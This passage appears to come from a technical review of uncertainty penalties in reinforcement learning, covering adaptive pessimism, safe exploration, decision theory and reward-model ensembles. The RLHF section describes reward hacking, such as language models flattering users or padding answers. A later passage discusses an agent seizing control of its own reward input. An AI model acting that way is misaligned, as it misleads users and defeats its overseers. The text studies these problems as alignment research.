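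The bandit's two options may also have caused the failure. The paper gives them as k = 0 and k = √2 (about 1.41), and describes the second as equivalent to TOP's own penalty. But on a scale where 0.5 gives the minimum of two critics, TOP's penalty is 1/√2 (about 0.71). If the experiments used the printed value, the bandit had to choose between no penalty and one twice as heavy as TOP's. Even with perfect feedback, it could not have settled on 0.34 for Walker or 0.53 for Ant.

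The bandit did better in a test on three tasks with camera images. After 3 million frames, DrQv2, which always takes the minimum, had an average score of 545. The average was 583 with TOP's bandit, which switches between two weights, and 635 with GPL. Almost all of GPL's lead over the bandit came from one task, in which a four-legged robot learns to run.

GPL can also treat the actor and the targets differently, using a method Cetin and Celiktutan call pessimism annealing. They subtract 0.5 from the actor's penalty at the start of training and gradually reduce this amount to zero. Because k starts at 0.5, the actor begins neutral and ends up as pessimistic as the targets. On 12 tasks with images, annealing raised GPL's average from 720 to 744. More than half of this gain came from the Walker running task, where GPL's results without annealing varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation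 of 298.

### Testing the penalty on data kept aside

One weakness of GPL is that it uses the critics to check their own targets. The critics train to match these targets, so B shrinks as the match improves, even if the targets are wrong. An agent that trains many times on the same steps can fit the targets so closely that B is near zero even if its value estimates are still biased.

Validation Pessimism Learning (VPL), the method that Nauman and colleagues propose, therefore keeps a small share of the recorded steps in a separate validation buffer. The actor and critics never train on these steps. The agent uses them only to adjust k, by reducing the average of

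(current estimate − [r + γ(μ − kσ)])²

VPL measures disagreement by σ, so k = 1 gives the minimum of two critics. With B defined as before, a step of gradient descent gives

new k = old k + (learning rate × average of 2γσB)

This update gives more influence to steps on which the critics disagree. Suppose one step has a B of 1 and a σ of 0.1, while another has a B of −0.5 and a σ of 2. The average B is 0.25, so GPL would raise k. But changing k hardly affects the first step's target and strongly affects the second's, which is too low. VPL averages σB instead, which gives −0.45, so it lowers k.

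Cetin and Celiktutan had tried a similar squared error on ordinary training data and found that it made learning unstable. The squared error may have worked for Nauman and colleagues because VPL computes it on separate data, though the two groups also used different agents.

Setting data aside slows learning, because the actor and critics have fewer steps to learn from. To measure the slowdown, Nauman and colleagues trained agents that kept a validation buffer but never used it. Agents that set aside up to an eighth of their data caught up with ordinary ones by the end of a million steps, but those that set aside half did not. Setting aside about 3% was enough to get most of the gain from adjusting k. The slowdown matters more in runs of fewer than about 250,000 steps.

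The main test covered ten tasks from DeepMind Control and ten robot-arm tasks from MetaWorld, with ten runs each. All the agents had the same networks and two critics, and differed only in how they set the penalty. VPL scored 48% higher than the fixed minimum with two training updates per step and 27% higher with 16 updates. It also beat GPL, TOP and On-policy Pessimism Learning, which estimates the true values from the rewards in recent steps. VPL was less sensitive to the learning rate for k than GPL and On-policy Pessimism Learning.

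VPL helped most on the robot-arm tasks. In the earlier comparison of 64 versions of SAC, using the minimum hurt performance on tasks from the same suite. Part of VPL's gain over the minimum may therefore simply come from being less pessimistic. Its lead over the other adaptive methods is better evidence that the update itself helps.

VPL still assumes, like GPL, that the estimates for recorded actions are right on average. If γ is 0.99 and every estimate is 10 too high, the targets are 9.9 too high. B is then −0.1, so both methods would lower the penalty slightly even though the agent overestimates everything. Separate data can show whether the critics have overfitted particular steps, but not whether the estimates and targets share an error. Comparing the estimates with complete returns would reveal a shared error, but this requires new episodes with the current policy.

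### Moving from a fixed dataset to new data

An agent that first learns from a fixed dataset and then collects its own data has a reason to change its weight. Pessimism keeps the agent close to the behaviour in the dataset, and the agent needs less pessimism once it can correct its mistakes by trying actions.

Dropping the penalty at once can be harmful, though. The critics may still overrate many actions that the dataset doesn't cover, and without the penalty the actor would move towards those actions. The agent would then perform worse than it did before it had any new data, which is a serious problem if it controls a real machine.

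ENOTO, a 2024 method for this transition, keeps an ensemble of critics throughout. Once the agent is online, ENOTO makes the value targets less pessimistic and uses the ensemble to guide exploration. An ensemble makes a gradual change easy because the agent can combine the same critics in different ways without retraining them. For example, if ten critics have independent, normally distributed errors, their lowest estimate averages 1.54 standard deviations below the mean. Taking the lower estimate in every possible pair of critics and averaging the results reduces this penalty by almost two thirds, to 0.56 standard deviations.

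GPL and VPL could in principle make such a change automatically, since they lower the penalty when the targets look too low. But they respond only to bias, and an agent with unbiased targets may still need to explore unfamiliar actions once it can learn from them. The actor's weight therefore needs a separate rule.

### One weight for every task?

The best weight varied between tasks in both the USAC and GPL experiments, but not in the same way. USAC did best with −1 in the targets on Ant, Humanoid and Walker, whereas GPL's penalties for the same three robots ranged from −0.7 to −1.7. The USAC search could not have found −1.7, because the most pessimistic weight it tried in the targets was −1.

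The best weight may also change within a task. Cetin and Celiktutan compared value estimates with actual returns for two versions of SAC with fixed penalties. The bias in the estimates varied between robots, between stages of training, and even between runs that differed only in their random starting conditions. Pessimistic targets distort the values for as long as the critics disagree, and in Nauman and colleagues' experiments the disagreement did not disappear. This is a reason to lower the penalty over time.

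The best weight also depends on the agent's design. When Ciosek and colleagues increased the number of training updates per step from one to four, the actor's weight found by their search changed from −3.65 to −2.54. The search tried each setting in only one run, so some of this change may be due to chance. BRO did well with a weight of zero on all 40 of its tasks, so a single weight can work across many tasks if other parts of the agent limit overestimation.

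## Does pessimism make an agent safe?

The experiments on choosing β scored agents mainly by their rewards. Safety is a separate goal, because a robot can earn a high average return and still occasionally drive off a ledge. The argument that pessimism makes an agent safer has three steps, each of which can fail: accidents tend to happen in unfamiliar situations, σ is high in those situations, and an agent with a negative β therefore avoids them.

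### Staying away from a gap in the data

Filos and colleagues tested the last step in their 5×5 grid, where the agent's data again lacked the top-left cell. The agent started in the opposite corner and always took the action with the lowest σ. They then changed the environment so that random moves replaced 50% of the agent's choices instead of 10%. Over 100 repetitions, the agent still reached the missing cell less often than an agent that moved at random.

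The grid had no rewards and the missing cell was harmless. The test therefore shows that σ can keep an agent away from unfamiliar states even when many of its moves go wrong, but it does not show that this prevents harm. It also does not measure how much reward an agent loses by being this cautious, because the agent ignored μ.

### Deciding when to turn back

A robot that falls over or pushes an object out of reach may be unable to continue until a person resets it. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) tried to prevent this by training two policies together, one to do the task and one to return to the starting state. Before each action, an ensemble of critics estimates how well the return policy would do afterwards. If the estimate is below a threshold, the agent skips the action and the return policy takes over.

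The researchers compared three ways of turning the critics' estimates into a decision. Suppose five critics estimate the probability of getting back as 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, and the threshold for continuing is 0.4. A pessimistic agent uses the lowest estimate, 0.3, and turns back. A neutral agent uses the mean, 0.6, and an optimistic agent uses the highest, 0.9, so both continue. At a threshold of 0.7, only the optimistic agent continues.

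In a small grid, only the optimistic agent explored efficiently, and the pessimistic and neutral agents failed to solve the task at higher thresholds. On simulated robots, the choice of rule made little difference to the final reward or the number of manual resets.

The threshold mattered more than pessimism. In the grid, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 reduced manual resets by 78% without lengthening training. For a robot arm that pushes a puck, a high threshold reduced them by 33% with almost no loss of reward. One possible reason is that σ was similar for most actions. Requiring μ − kσ to exceed a threshold q is the same as requiring μ to exceed q + kσ, so if σ is the same everywhere, pessimism only raises the threshold.

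Using an ensemble of critics also helped. With a single critic, the robot arm failed to learn its task and still needed many resets. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that much of the benefit comes from less biased predictions in unfamiliar states rather than from how the agent weights the critics' disagreement.

The agent cannot learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state, or a similar one, and needed a reset. The method therefore reduces the number of accidents but relies on some of them for training. It also treats all resets as equally bad, so a broken wine glass counts the same as a block that is out of reach.

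### A separate estimate of harm

An agent with a single value estimate cannot distinguish doubt about benefits from doubt about harm. Constrained reinforcement learning gives it a second estimate, of future cost, where cost is a number that the designer assigns to events such as collisions. The agent then maximises reward while keeping the cost below a limit. Because a high cost is bad, caution means adding the disagreement:

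cautious cost = μ + kσ

where μ and σ now describe the cost estimates and k is positive. If two critics predict costs of 2 and 6 and the limit is 5, the mean of 4 is acceptable but the cautious cost of 6 is not. McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe an earlier method that draws a new action whenever a cautious estimate exceeds the limit.

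Caution can also prevent an agent from finding the safe solution. McCarthy and colleagues demonstrate this in a maze with two paths and a cost limit of 5. The short path costs 2, or 20 in the 15% of episodes when a guard is there. The long path always costs 4. On average, the short path costs 0.85 × 2 + 0.15 × 20 = 4.7, which is within the limit, but the worst 5% of outcomes all cost 20. To avoid such outcomes, an agent should take the long path.

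Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic (WCSAC) is designed for this kind of problem. It learns the distribution of possible costs and limits the tail cost, the average over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes, so it is cautious about aleatoric uncertainty. WCSAC learned to take the long path in only six of ten runs, and in three of ten when the guard was there 10% of the time. McCarthy and colleagues found that it could get stuck and take neither path. They attribute this to the agent overestimating the long path's cost and exploring the path too little to correct the estimate.

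Their own method, Optimistic Risk-averse Actor-Critic (ORAC), keeps the limit on the tail cost but is optimistic about epistemic uncertainty while it explores. It scores actions by

(reward mean + k₁ × reward disagreement) − λ × optimistic tail cost

To get the optimistic tail cost, ORAC subtracts k₂σ from the critics' mean estimate at each point of the cost distribution. The agent therefore explores actions that may have a low cost, but avoids those that the critics agree carry a small chance of a very high cost. The multiplier λ falls when the optimistic cost is below the limit and rises when it is above. For example, if λ starts at 3 and the limit is 5, an optimistic cost of 3 lowers λ to 1 and a cost of 7 raises it to 5.

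As in OAC, this score shifts only the actions the agent takes to collect data, and the shift falls to zero during training. ORAC learned the long path in all ten runs with the more frequent guard and in eight with the less frequent one.

The researchers also tested ORAC on two navigation tasks with obstacles. They ran each agent ten times and set a limit of 10 on the tail cost. The table shows results after training, with costs above the limit in bold. A 50% tail is the worst half of the episodes, and a 25% tail is the worst quarter.

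| Task and tail | WCSAC reward | ORAC reward | WCSAC tail cost | ORAC tail cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching goals, 50% | 33.8 | 34.2 | 8.7 | 8.9 |
| Reaching goals, 25% | 32.1 | 32.8 | **10.6** | 10.0 |
| Pressing buttons, 50% | 14.2 | 13.9 | **11.9** | 9.6 |
| Pressing buttons, 25% | 10.1 | 11.2 | **11.4** | **12.7** |

WCSAC exceeds the limit in three of the four settings and ORAC in one, but these differences are mostly small compared with the variation between runs. Limiting the tail cost matters more than optimism here. A version of SAC that limited only the average cost earned slightly more reward on both tasks, but its average costs were 15.5 and 19.7, compared with 5.0 and 6.7 for WCSAC with a 50% tail.

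In a third task, the agent kept a building comfortable while limiting its demand for electricity. ORAC earned more reward than WCSAC and had about 7% fewer temperature violations during power cuts. Its tail cost was slightly higher, at 702.8 against 699.7, but below the limit of 720.

ORAC deliberately tries actions that may be costly, and McCarthy and colleagues state that it does not guarantee safe exploration. They aim for an agent that is safe after training. That goal is reasonable in a simulator, but less reasonable for a machine that could injure someone while it learns.

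### Training against an adversary

Curi, Bogunovic and Krause (2021), in *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also combine optimism and pessimism. Their algorithm, RH-UCRL, learns a model of the environment and trains the agent against an adversary that controls disturbances, such as ice on a road. The agent chooses its policy assuming that the adversary will pick the most harmful disturbance, but that anything still unknown about the environment is as favourable as the data allow. The adversary chooses its disturbance assuming that the unknowns are as bad for the agent as the data allow.

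Suppose hard braking is worth 10 on a dry road and between 2 and 8 on ice, while gentle braking is worth 7 on a dry road and between 6 and 6.5 on ice. Using the highest estimates, the worst case is 8 for hard braking and 6.5 for gentle braking, so the agent brakes hard. The adversary chooses ice, where hard braking might be worth only 2. If it turns out to be worth 4 in this trial, the agent switches to gentle braking. When training ends, RH-UCRL returns the policy with the best pessimistic worst case, which is gentle braking.

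Curi and colleagues prove that the agent's average regret in the worst case tends towards zero for some classes of model. The proof assumes that, with high probability, the environment's true behaviour is everywhere within a known multiple of σ of the model's prediction. Neural networks do not guarantee this. The regret bound also grows exponentially with episode length.

To test the result, the researchers froze each trained policy and trained a new adversary against it. On simulated robots, RH-UCRL generally had the best worst-case returns and was the only algorithm to find a robust policy for balancing a pendulum. The researchers measured returns rather than safety violations, so harm counted only if it lowered the reward. The method also needs experience of bad conditions, so a car that learns to brake on ice this way has to brake on ice during training.

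### A guarantee about events that have never happened

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) asked how an agent could avoid failures that it has never experienced and its designers cannot describe. Their agent starts with a countable set of world-models, each a complete hypothesis about how observations and rewards follow from actions. It gives each model a probability, which it updates with Bayes' rule. It then selects models, starting with the most probable, until their total probability exceeds a set level, and follows the policy whose worst-case value across these models is highest.

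Cohen and Hutter call this level β, but it is a credence between 0 and 1, not a weight on σ, so we will call it q. The following example has three world-models and two actions.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 90% | 7% | 3% |
| Value of the familiar action | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Value of the new action | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 |

At q = 0.95, the agent keeps the first two models. The new action is worth at least 0.8 in both, so the agent takes it. At q = 0.98, the agent also keeps the third model, in which the new action is worth nothing, so it takes the familiar action even though the new action has an average value of 0.87.

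A pessimistic agent explores little on its own, so it can let a mentor choose an action. The mentor may be a person or a policy that designers know to be safe. At each step, the agent randomly draws a world-model and a model of the mentor from its beliefs and calculates how well the mentor would do. It defers to the mentor if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its worst-case value is zero.

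The main safety theorem concerns any event E that has not yet happened. The probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time by its own choice is at most

(1 − q) / w

where w is the initial probability of a particular world-model. This model matches the real world until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. No evidence can count against it relative to the true model before E happens, because the two make the same predictions. If q is high enough, the agent keeps this model among those it considers. Any action that causes E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent picks another action or defers to the mentor.

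q may need to be extremely close to 1. If w is one in a million, q = 0.99 gives a bound of 10,000, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. Reducing the bound to 1% requires q = 0.99999999. Letting the mentor act first can help the agent identify the real world, but it cannot change the relative probability of the two models before E happens.

Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent's policy eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's in value, and the probability of deferring falls to zero. As q approaches 1, the agent almost certainly never takes an action that the mentor would never take, provided that a program within the permitted computing limits can identify such actions. But it does not simply imitate the mentor. In one example, the mentor chooses heads or tails at random, although heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 0.5. The agent learns to choose heads more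 than half the time, whatever the value of q.

These results assume that the true environment is among the agent's world-models, that the mentor's policy is among its mentor-models, and that real rewards never fall below some positive number. A program must also be able to detect E within the computing limits that define the set of world-models. The theorem covers only the agent's own choices, so the designers must trust the mentor not to cause E.

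The agent depends on the mentor for much of its exploration, and the theorems don't establish how long it takes to match the mentor. Computing its policy is impractical unless the set of models is very simple. The guarantee also applies to good events, so an agent pessimistic enough to avoid causing a new kind of disaster may also leave a new kind of cure to its mentor.

The guarantee depends on the agent's hypotheses including a world where E is disastrous, even though nothing in the data suggests this. An ordinary ensemble trained on accident-free data may have no member that predicts an accident, in which case subtracting σ does not account for that risk.

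### When the cautious choice is harmful

Pessimism can make harm more likely if the value estimate leaves the harm out. Suppose a delivery robot can cross a flower bed for a reward of 10 or go around it for a reward of 8, and the reward doesn't account for damage to the flowers. The critics agree about the direct route, so its σ is 0, and disagree a little about the detour, whose σ is 1. The direct route scores 2 points higher than the detour at β = 0 and 3 points higher at β = −1.

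A separate cost estimate solves this problem only if the designer thinks to include damage to the flowers. Cohen and Hutter's theorem applies even if nobody has described the harm, but it covers only the first occurrence. If the mentor has already driven across a flower bed, the theorem no longer rules out the agent doing the same.

Cohen and Hutter also discuss an agent that might seize control of its own reward. Suppose an operator types in the reward, and the agent considers two hypotheses: its reward is whatever someone types, or it is the operator's satisfaction. Taking over the keyboard has a high value under the first hypothesis and a low one under the second, so a pessimistic agent that keeps both hypotheses has little reason to do it. They call this argument informal and warn against relying on it without more rigorous support.

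A pessimistic agent can also choose a dangerous action because it is familiar. In Chenreddy and Delage's machine example, a risk-seeking operator produces many records of running a badly worn machine and few of replacing it early. Suppose the agent values continued running at 4 with a σ of 0.1 and early replacement at 5 with a σ of 2. At β = −1 the scores are 3.9 and 3, so the agent keeps the worn machine running even though its mean estimate is higher for replacing it.

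A pessimistic agent also needs a safe default action. A robot arm can often stop safely, but a car that stops in a fast lane is dangerous. In McCarthy and colleagues' maze, an agent that takes neither path avoids the penalties on both, but this would be a serious failure if it were carrying urgent medicine. Cohen and Hutter's agent asks its mentor when every option has a worst-case value of zero, which helps only if the mentor can respond in time.

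### Penalising disagreement among reward models

Developers of language models face similar problems when they use reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to give higher scores to the answers they prefer. The language model then learns to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour. Because the reward model is imperfect, the language model can learn to raise the score without writing better answers, which is called reward hacking. For example, it may flatter the user or make its answers unnecessarily long.

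In 2023, Coste and co-authors proposed using an ensemble of reward models and compared three ways of combining their scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance σ². According to *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026), the pessimistic rules reduced reward hacking. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) reached similar conclusions but found that ensemble members can fail in the same way. For instance, if every reward model favours long answers, they may all give a padded answer a high score, and the penalty for disagreement will be small.

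Hahami and colleagues derive all three rules from one formula. They imagine an adversary that can make low scores more probable but pays a price for departing from the ensemble's distribution. If τ sets this price, the resulting reward is

−τ ln(average of e^(−r/τ))

where r stands for the score from each reward model. A very high τ gives the mean, and a τ close to zero gives the lowest score. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula becomes

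μ − σ²/(2τ)

For example, suppose eight of ten reward models give an answer a score of 5 and the other two give it 0. The mean is 4 and the variance is 4.

| Price τ | Exact formula | μ − σ²/(2τ) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.78 | 3.80 |
| 1 | 1.58 | 2.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | −4.00 |

The approximation works well at τ = 10, but at τ = 0.25 it is far below the lowest of the ten models' scores. Hahami and colleagues still recommend it as a default for small ensembles, because a few scores give little information about the distribution beyond its mean and variance. Even the variance estimate is typically off by about 71% with five models.

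The paper suggests setting τ to the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original behaviour, which would save engineers from tuning a separate weight. But it notes that the two numbers do different jobs and need not be equal. The paper is purely theoretical, so it does not show that this choice works better in practice.

Pessimism does not follow from the mathematics alone. Hahami and colleagues also derive a Bayesian version that assumes no adversary, and it raises the reward when the scores are uncertain. They choose the pessimistic version because they are concerned that the language model will exploit errors in the scores.

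Even the pessimistic formula cannot detect an error that all the models share, because the adversary can only change the probabilities of scores that at least one model gives. Training can also make reward models overconfident, because the usual labels record only which answer people preferred. A preference held with 51% confidence gets the same label as one held with 99% confidence. Hahami and colleagues recommend training on the confidence levels instead.

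*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) uses either ensembles or prompts to estimate how uncertain the reward is, and accounts for this uncertainty when training the language model. It also mentions earlier work based on dropout. Osband and colleagues showed that the spread of dropout's estimates need not shrink as more data is collected.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Singha (2026) combines disagreement among value estimates with disagreement among the people who provide feedback, and gives less weight to rewards that seem unreliable. In the best case, the method reduced reward hacking by 93.6% compared with nine other algorithms. The tests used simple decision problems and simulated robots, so the result may not carry over to language models.

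Caution in one stage of training may even cause problems in the next. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) studied reasoning models that learn from fixed data and then continue learning online. It reports that a more conservative first stage can amplify reward hacking in the second, when the model moves into areas unfamiliar to the reward models. Conservatism here means staying close to a reference model, so the result is not direct evidence against penalising σ.

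An agent can also ask for help when a score is uncertain, as Cohen and Hutter's agent does. Hahami and colleagues cite a 2026 method that sends uncertain cases to a stronger language model to judge. This avoids penalising a good answer just because it is unusual. But if the method measures uncertainty by disagreement, it will never send the judge a bad answer that all the reward models score highly.

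## Is it rational to reward or penalise one's own uncertainty?

In the choice among A, B and C, the optimist and the pessimist each gave up one unit of estimated reward because of σ. The standard theory of rational choice offers no direct reason to do this. In this theory, an agent assigns probabilities to the possibilities and picks the option with the highest expected value, so σ has no role in a single, final choice. σ can matter in earlier choices, because an agent that tries an uncertain option may learn something that improves its later ones.

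### What trying an unknown option is worth

Suppose an unknown option pays either +1 every time or −1 every time, and the agent considers these equally likely. A safe option always pays 0.1. If the agent has only one choice left, the safe option is better because the unknown one pays 0 on average.

With two choices left, the agent can try the unknown option and then decide. The first try pays 0 on average. Half the time it reveals a payoff of 1, which the agent then takes again. The other half of the time it reveals a payoff of −1, and the agent switches to the safe option. The expected total is

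0 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55

Choosing the safe option twice gives only 0.2. This agent maximises expected value, including the benefit of what it will learn, and does not value uncertainty for its own sake.

Once the agent knows the answer, each later choice is worth 0.55 on average instead of 0.1. With T choices left, the information is therefore worth 0.45 × (T − 1), which is 4.05 with ten choices left, 0.45 with two and zero with one. If the agent's estimates for the unknown option are +1 and −1, μ is 0 and σ is 1, so it can use optimism as a shortcut for including the value of information in the option's score, by setting β to that value.

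A fixed β is a crude shortcut, though. At β = 0.2 the agent still picks the unknown option at the last choice, when it can no longer use what it learns. A large σ can also come with useless information. If the unknown option yields either −0.5 or −1.5, the agent should never take it, but any β above 2.2 makes it do so. Sometimes the agent can also observe the unknown payoff without choosing that option, just as an investor can see tomorrow's share price whether or not she buys the share today. It should then take the safe option first, for an expected total of 0.65.

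Calculating the value of information exactly soon becomes infeasible as the number of arms grows. After 100 choices, two arms that each either win or lose can produce 176,851 different records of wins and losses, and ten arms can produce more than 10²¹. An exact solution must account for how the agent's beliefs will change, which Ma and Lee describe as typically intractable. Planning as if the beliefs will stay fixed needs less computation, but it leaves out the value of learning.

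Ma and Lee's experiments show how much this omission can reduce returns. In Loop, a small task with two circular routes, one giving twice the reward of the other, the fixed-belief agent averaged a return of 233 over 500 runs. EUBRL, their algorithm with an uncertainty bonus, averaged 395. The gap was smaller in Chain, a task with five states, where the fixed-belief agent scored 3,078 and EUBRL 3,473. BEETLE, an older algorithm that aims at the exact solution, averaged only 1,754 in Chain, so an algorithm with a good bonus can outperform one that approximates the exact solution poorly.

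The bonus still depends on the agent's beliefs. Ma and Lee construct a two-armed bandit in which the agent starts out with wrong beliefs and so little uncertainty about them that it is likely to keep choosing the worse arm.

### Ellsberg's bets

The opposing view is that an aversion to unknown odds can be reasonable even when there is nothing left to learn. The classic argument for this view uses an urn. In the version on EconPort, a website with economics experiments, the urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A person bets on the colour of a ball drawn from the urn and wins $100 if they are right.

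Suppose an urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black. Yet many also prefer a bet on "black or yellow", which wins with exactly 60 of the balls, to a bet on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both choices, because if red is more likely than black, "red or yellow" must also be more likely than "black or yellow".

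This pattern violates Leonard Savage's axioms of rational choice, under which a person acts as if maximising expected utility with one set of probabilities. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) argued that many reasonable people do not wish to follow the axioms here, and that a simple rule describes their choices. His rule takes a weighted average of the expected value under a person's best guess at the probabilities and the lowest expected value the person considers reasonable. The less confident the person is in the best guess, the more weight the lowest value gets.

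The rule μ + βσ gives a similar result. In the table, each possible mix of black and yellow balls is one ensemble member, and expected winnings are in dollars.

| Bet | Range of estimates | μ | σ | Score at β = −0.5 | Score at β = +0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 33.3 | 33.3 | 0 | **33.3** | 33.3 |
| Black | 0 to 66.7 | 33.3 | 19.6 | 23.6 | **43.1** |
| Red or yellow | 33.3 to 100 | 66.7 | 19.6 | 56.9 | **76.4** |
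| Black or yellow | 66.7 | 66.7 | 0 | **66.7** | 66.7 |

Any negative β reproduces both of Ellsberg's choices, and any positive β reverses both. A neutral agent is indifferent each time.

Real people may be closer to neutral than the example suggests. In *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve looked for the point at which people become indifferent between known and unknown odds, and found that ambiguity aversion was only a secondary phenomenon. Either way, we can't infer how an agent ought to choose from how people choose.

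### Theories that allow the aversion

Economists have developed several theories in which disliking unknown odds is a consistent preference. Each can turn an ensemble's estimates into a single score.

In 1951, Leonid Hurwicz proposed taking a weighted average of the worst and best cases. With two estimates, this average equals μ + βσ. If the lower estimate has a weight of α, then β = 1 − 2α, which runs from −1 for a complete pessimist to +1 for a complete optimist. With more estimates, the score depends only on the lowest and highest. For estimates of 0, 8, 8 and 8, equal weights give a score of 4, although the mean is 6.

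Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler's maxmin expected utility, from 1989, scores each option by its lowest expected value across a set of probability distributions. If the set contains every distribution over which ensemble member is right, the score is the ensemble's lowest estimate for that option.

A smaller set gives a penalty proportional to σ. Let the set contain the distributions within a distance of k/√N from equal probabilities, where distance is the square root of the sum of squared differences. The worst distribution in the set moves probability from high estimates to low ones:

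pᵢ = 1/N − k(Qᵢ − μ) / (Nσ)

The expected value under these probabilities is μ − kσ. For action C, with estimates of 0, 4, 4 and 8, a k of 0.5 gives probabilities of 0.43, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.07 and a score of 2.59. An optimist who uses the best distribution in the same set gets μ + kσ. Grant and Kajii derive a formula of this kind on a restricted domain in *The epsilon-Gini-contamination multiple priors model admits a linear-mean-standard-deviation utility representation*. Some restriction is necessary because a large k can make some probabilities negative.

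Gajdos, Hayashi and colleagues (2008) separate what an agent knows from how cautious it is. The available information determines the set of distributions, and the agent's preferences determine how far it shrinks that set towards its centre before taking the worst case. If the set for C contains every distribution and the agent shrinks it halfway, C scores 2, midway between the mean and the lowest estimate.

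The smooth ambiguity model, which Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji published in 2005, passes each estimate through a curved function, averages the results and converts the average back, rather than singling out a worst case. Hahami and colleagues apply this formula to reward models with an exponential curve, which makes the penalty roughly proportional to the variance σ², not to σ.

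Grant and Polak (2011), in *Mean-Dispersion Preferences and Constant Absolute Uncertainty Aversion*, describe a broad class of preferences, including many known models, that score an option by its mean minus some measure of dispersion. The score μ − kσ has the same form. The class is defined by the property that adding 10 to every estimate raises the score by exactly 10, so the penalty does not depend on how good the option is. Chambers, Grant and colleagues relax this, so that an agent could, for instance, penalise the same σ less when the mean is high.

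| Theory | Score for C (estimates 0, 4, 4, 8) | Same as μ + βσ? |
|---|---|---|
| Hurwicz, with 75% weight on the worst case | 2.00 | only with two estimates |
| Maxmin over every distribution | 0.00 | only with two estimates |
| Maxmin over distributions near equal probabilities, k = 0.5 | 2.59 | yes, if k is small enough |
| Smooth ambiguity, −2 ln(average of e^(−Q/2)) | 2.26 | no, roughly a variance penalty |

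Decision theory therefore permits μ + βσ but does not favour it over other scores, so an engineer who accepts Ellsberg's argument still has to choose among them.

### The Bayesian replies

Defenders of expected value have several answers to Ellsberg. One, from Howard Raiffa in 1961, is that a person can remove the ambiguity with a coin. Suppose she bets on black if the coin lands heads and on yellow if it lands tails. If the urn has 10 black balls and 50 yellow ones, her chance of winning is half of 10/90 plus half of 50/90, which is one third. Every other mix gives the same result, so this bet is as good as a bet on red. If she has no reason to favour black or yellow, it is hard to see why a bet on either colour should be worth less than a bet on red before the toss.

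An ambiguity-averse agent can accept this by measuring σ for its whole policy, including any random choices, as Chenreddy and Delage do with their ellipsoid. The coin policy then has a σ of zero, even though the black and yellow bets each have a high σ.

Another reply is that an ambiguity-averse agent may pay to avoid information. Take a maxmin agent that considers every mix of balls possible. It values "black or yellow" at $66.70 and "red or yellow" at $33.30, so it prefers the former. Suppose the agent must choose between these bets after someone draws the ball and tells it whether the ball is yellow. If the ball is yellow, both bets win. If not, the chance of black lies between 0 and two thirds and the chance of red between one third and 1, so the agent picks "red or yellow". It can foresee this choice, which it values less in advance, so it would pay up to about $33 not to be told.

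The agent can avoid this by committing to its original plan, but then it must ignore its preference when it later has to choose. An expected-value agent never loses from free information, since it can always make the choice it would have made without the information.

A third reply is that some apparent aversion to ambiguity is a belief about the odds. Someone who suspects that the organiser put few black balls in the urn should lower her estimate for black, and needs no separate penalty for uncertainty. Likewise, an agent can correct for overestimation bias without being averse to uncertainty. Any penalty beyond such corrections needs a defence like Ellsberg's.

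### What kind of preference the formula describes

If the agent's belief about a value is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the score μ + βσ is a quantile of that belief. At β = −1 the score is about the 16th percentile, so the agent believes there is an 84% chance that the true value is higher than the score. At β = −2 it is about the 2nd percentile, at β = 0 the median, and at β = +1 about the 84th percentile.

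This reading fails when the estimates are lopsided. Suppose nine of ten members give an action a value of 0 and the tenth gives 10. For another action, nine give 2 and the tenth gives −8. Both have a μ of 1 and a σ of 3, so they have the same score at every β, even though one has a small chance of a large gain and the other a small chance of a large loss.

The penalty also depends on uncertainty that the choice cannot affect. Suppose one action has a μ of 5 and a σ of 3, and another has a μ of 4 and a σ of 1. At β = −1 they score 2 and 3, so the agent takes the second. Now add to both an independent source of uncertainty with mean 0 and standard deviation 4, such as doubt about a later stage that follows either action. The σ values become 5 and 4.12, the scores become 0 and −0.12, and the agent switches to the first.

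A variance penalty does not have this problem, because the variances of independent quantities add, so the extra variance of 16 lowers both scores equally. But it depends on the units of reward. With a weight of −0.4 on the variance, an action with a μ of 5 and a variance of 2 scores 4.2 and beats a certain reward of 4. If every reward is ten times larger, the action scores 50 − 0.4 × 200 = −30 and loses to a certain reward of 40. With μ + βσ, the choice would stay the same.

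### Can expected utility justify the penalty?

Nauman and Cygan try to ground the pessimism of TD3 and SAC in expected utility. They treat the critics' estimates as possible values and suppose that the agent maximises the average of a utility function of these values. Its score for an action is the certainty equivalent, the sure value that would have the same utility. For the exponential function e^(2βV), where V is the value, this is

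ln(average of e^(2βV)) / (2β)

A negative β makes the agent cautious. The exponential e^x is approximately 1 + x + x²/2 when x is small, and with this approximation the certainty equivalent becomes

μ + βσ²

Nauman and Cygan's theorem yields a variance penalty, but TD3, SAC and their own agent use the standard deviation. The scores below, at β = −1, show that the difference is substantial.

| Two critics' estimates | Exact certainty equivalent | μ − σ² | μ − σ (the lower estimate) |
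|---|---|---|---|
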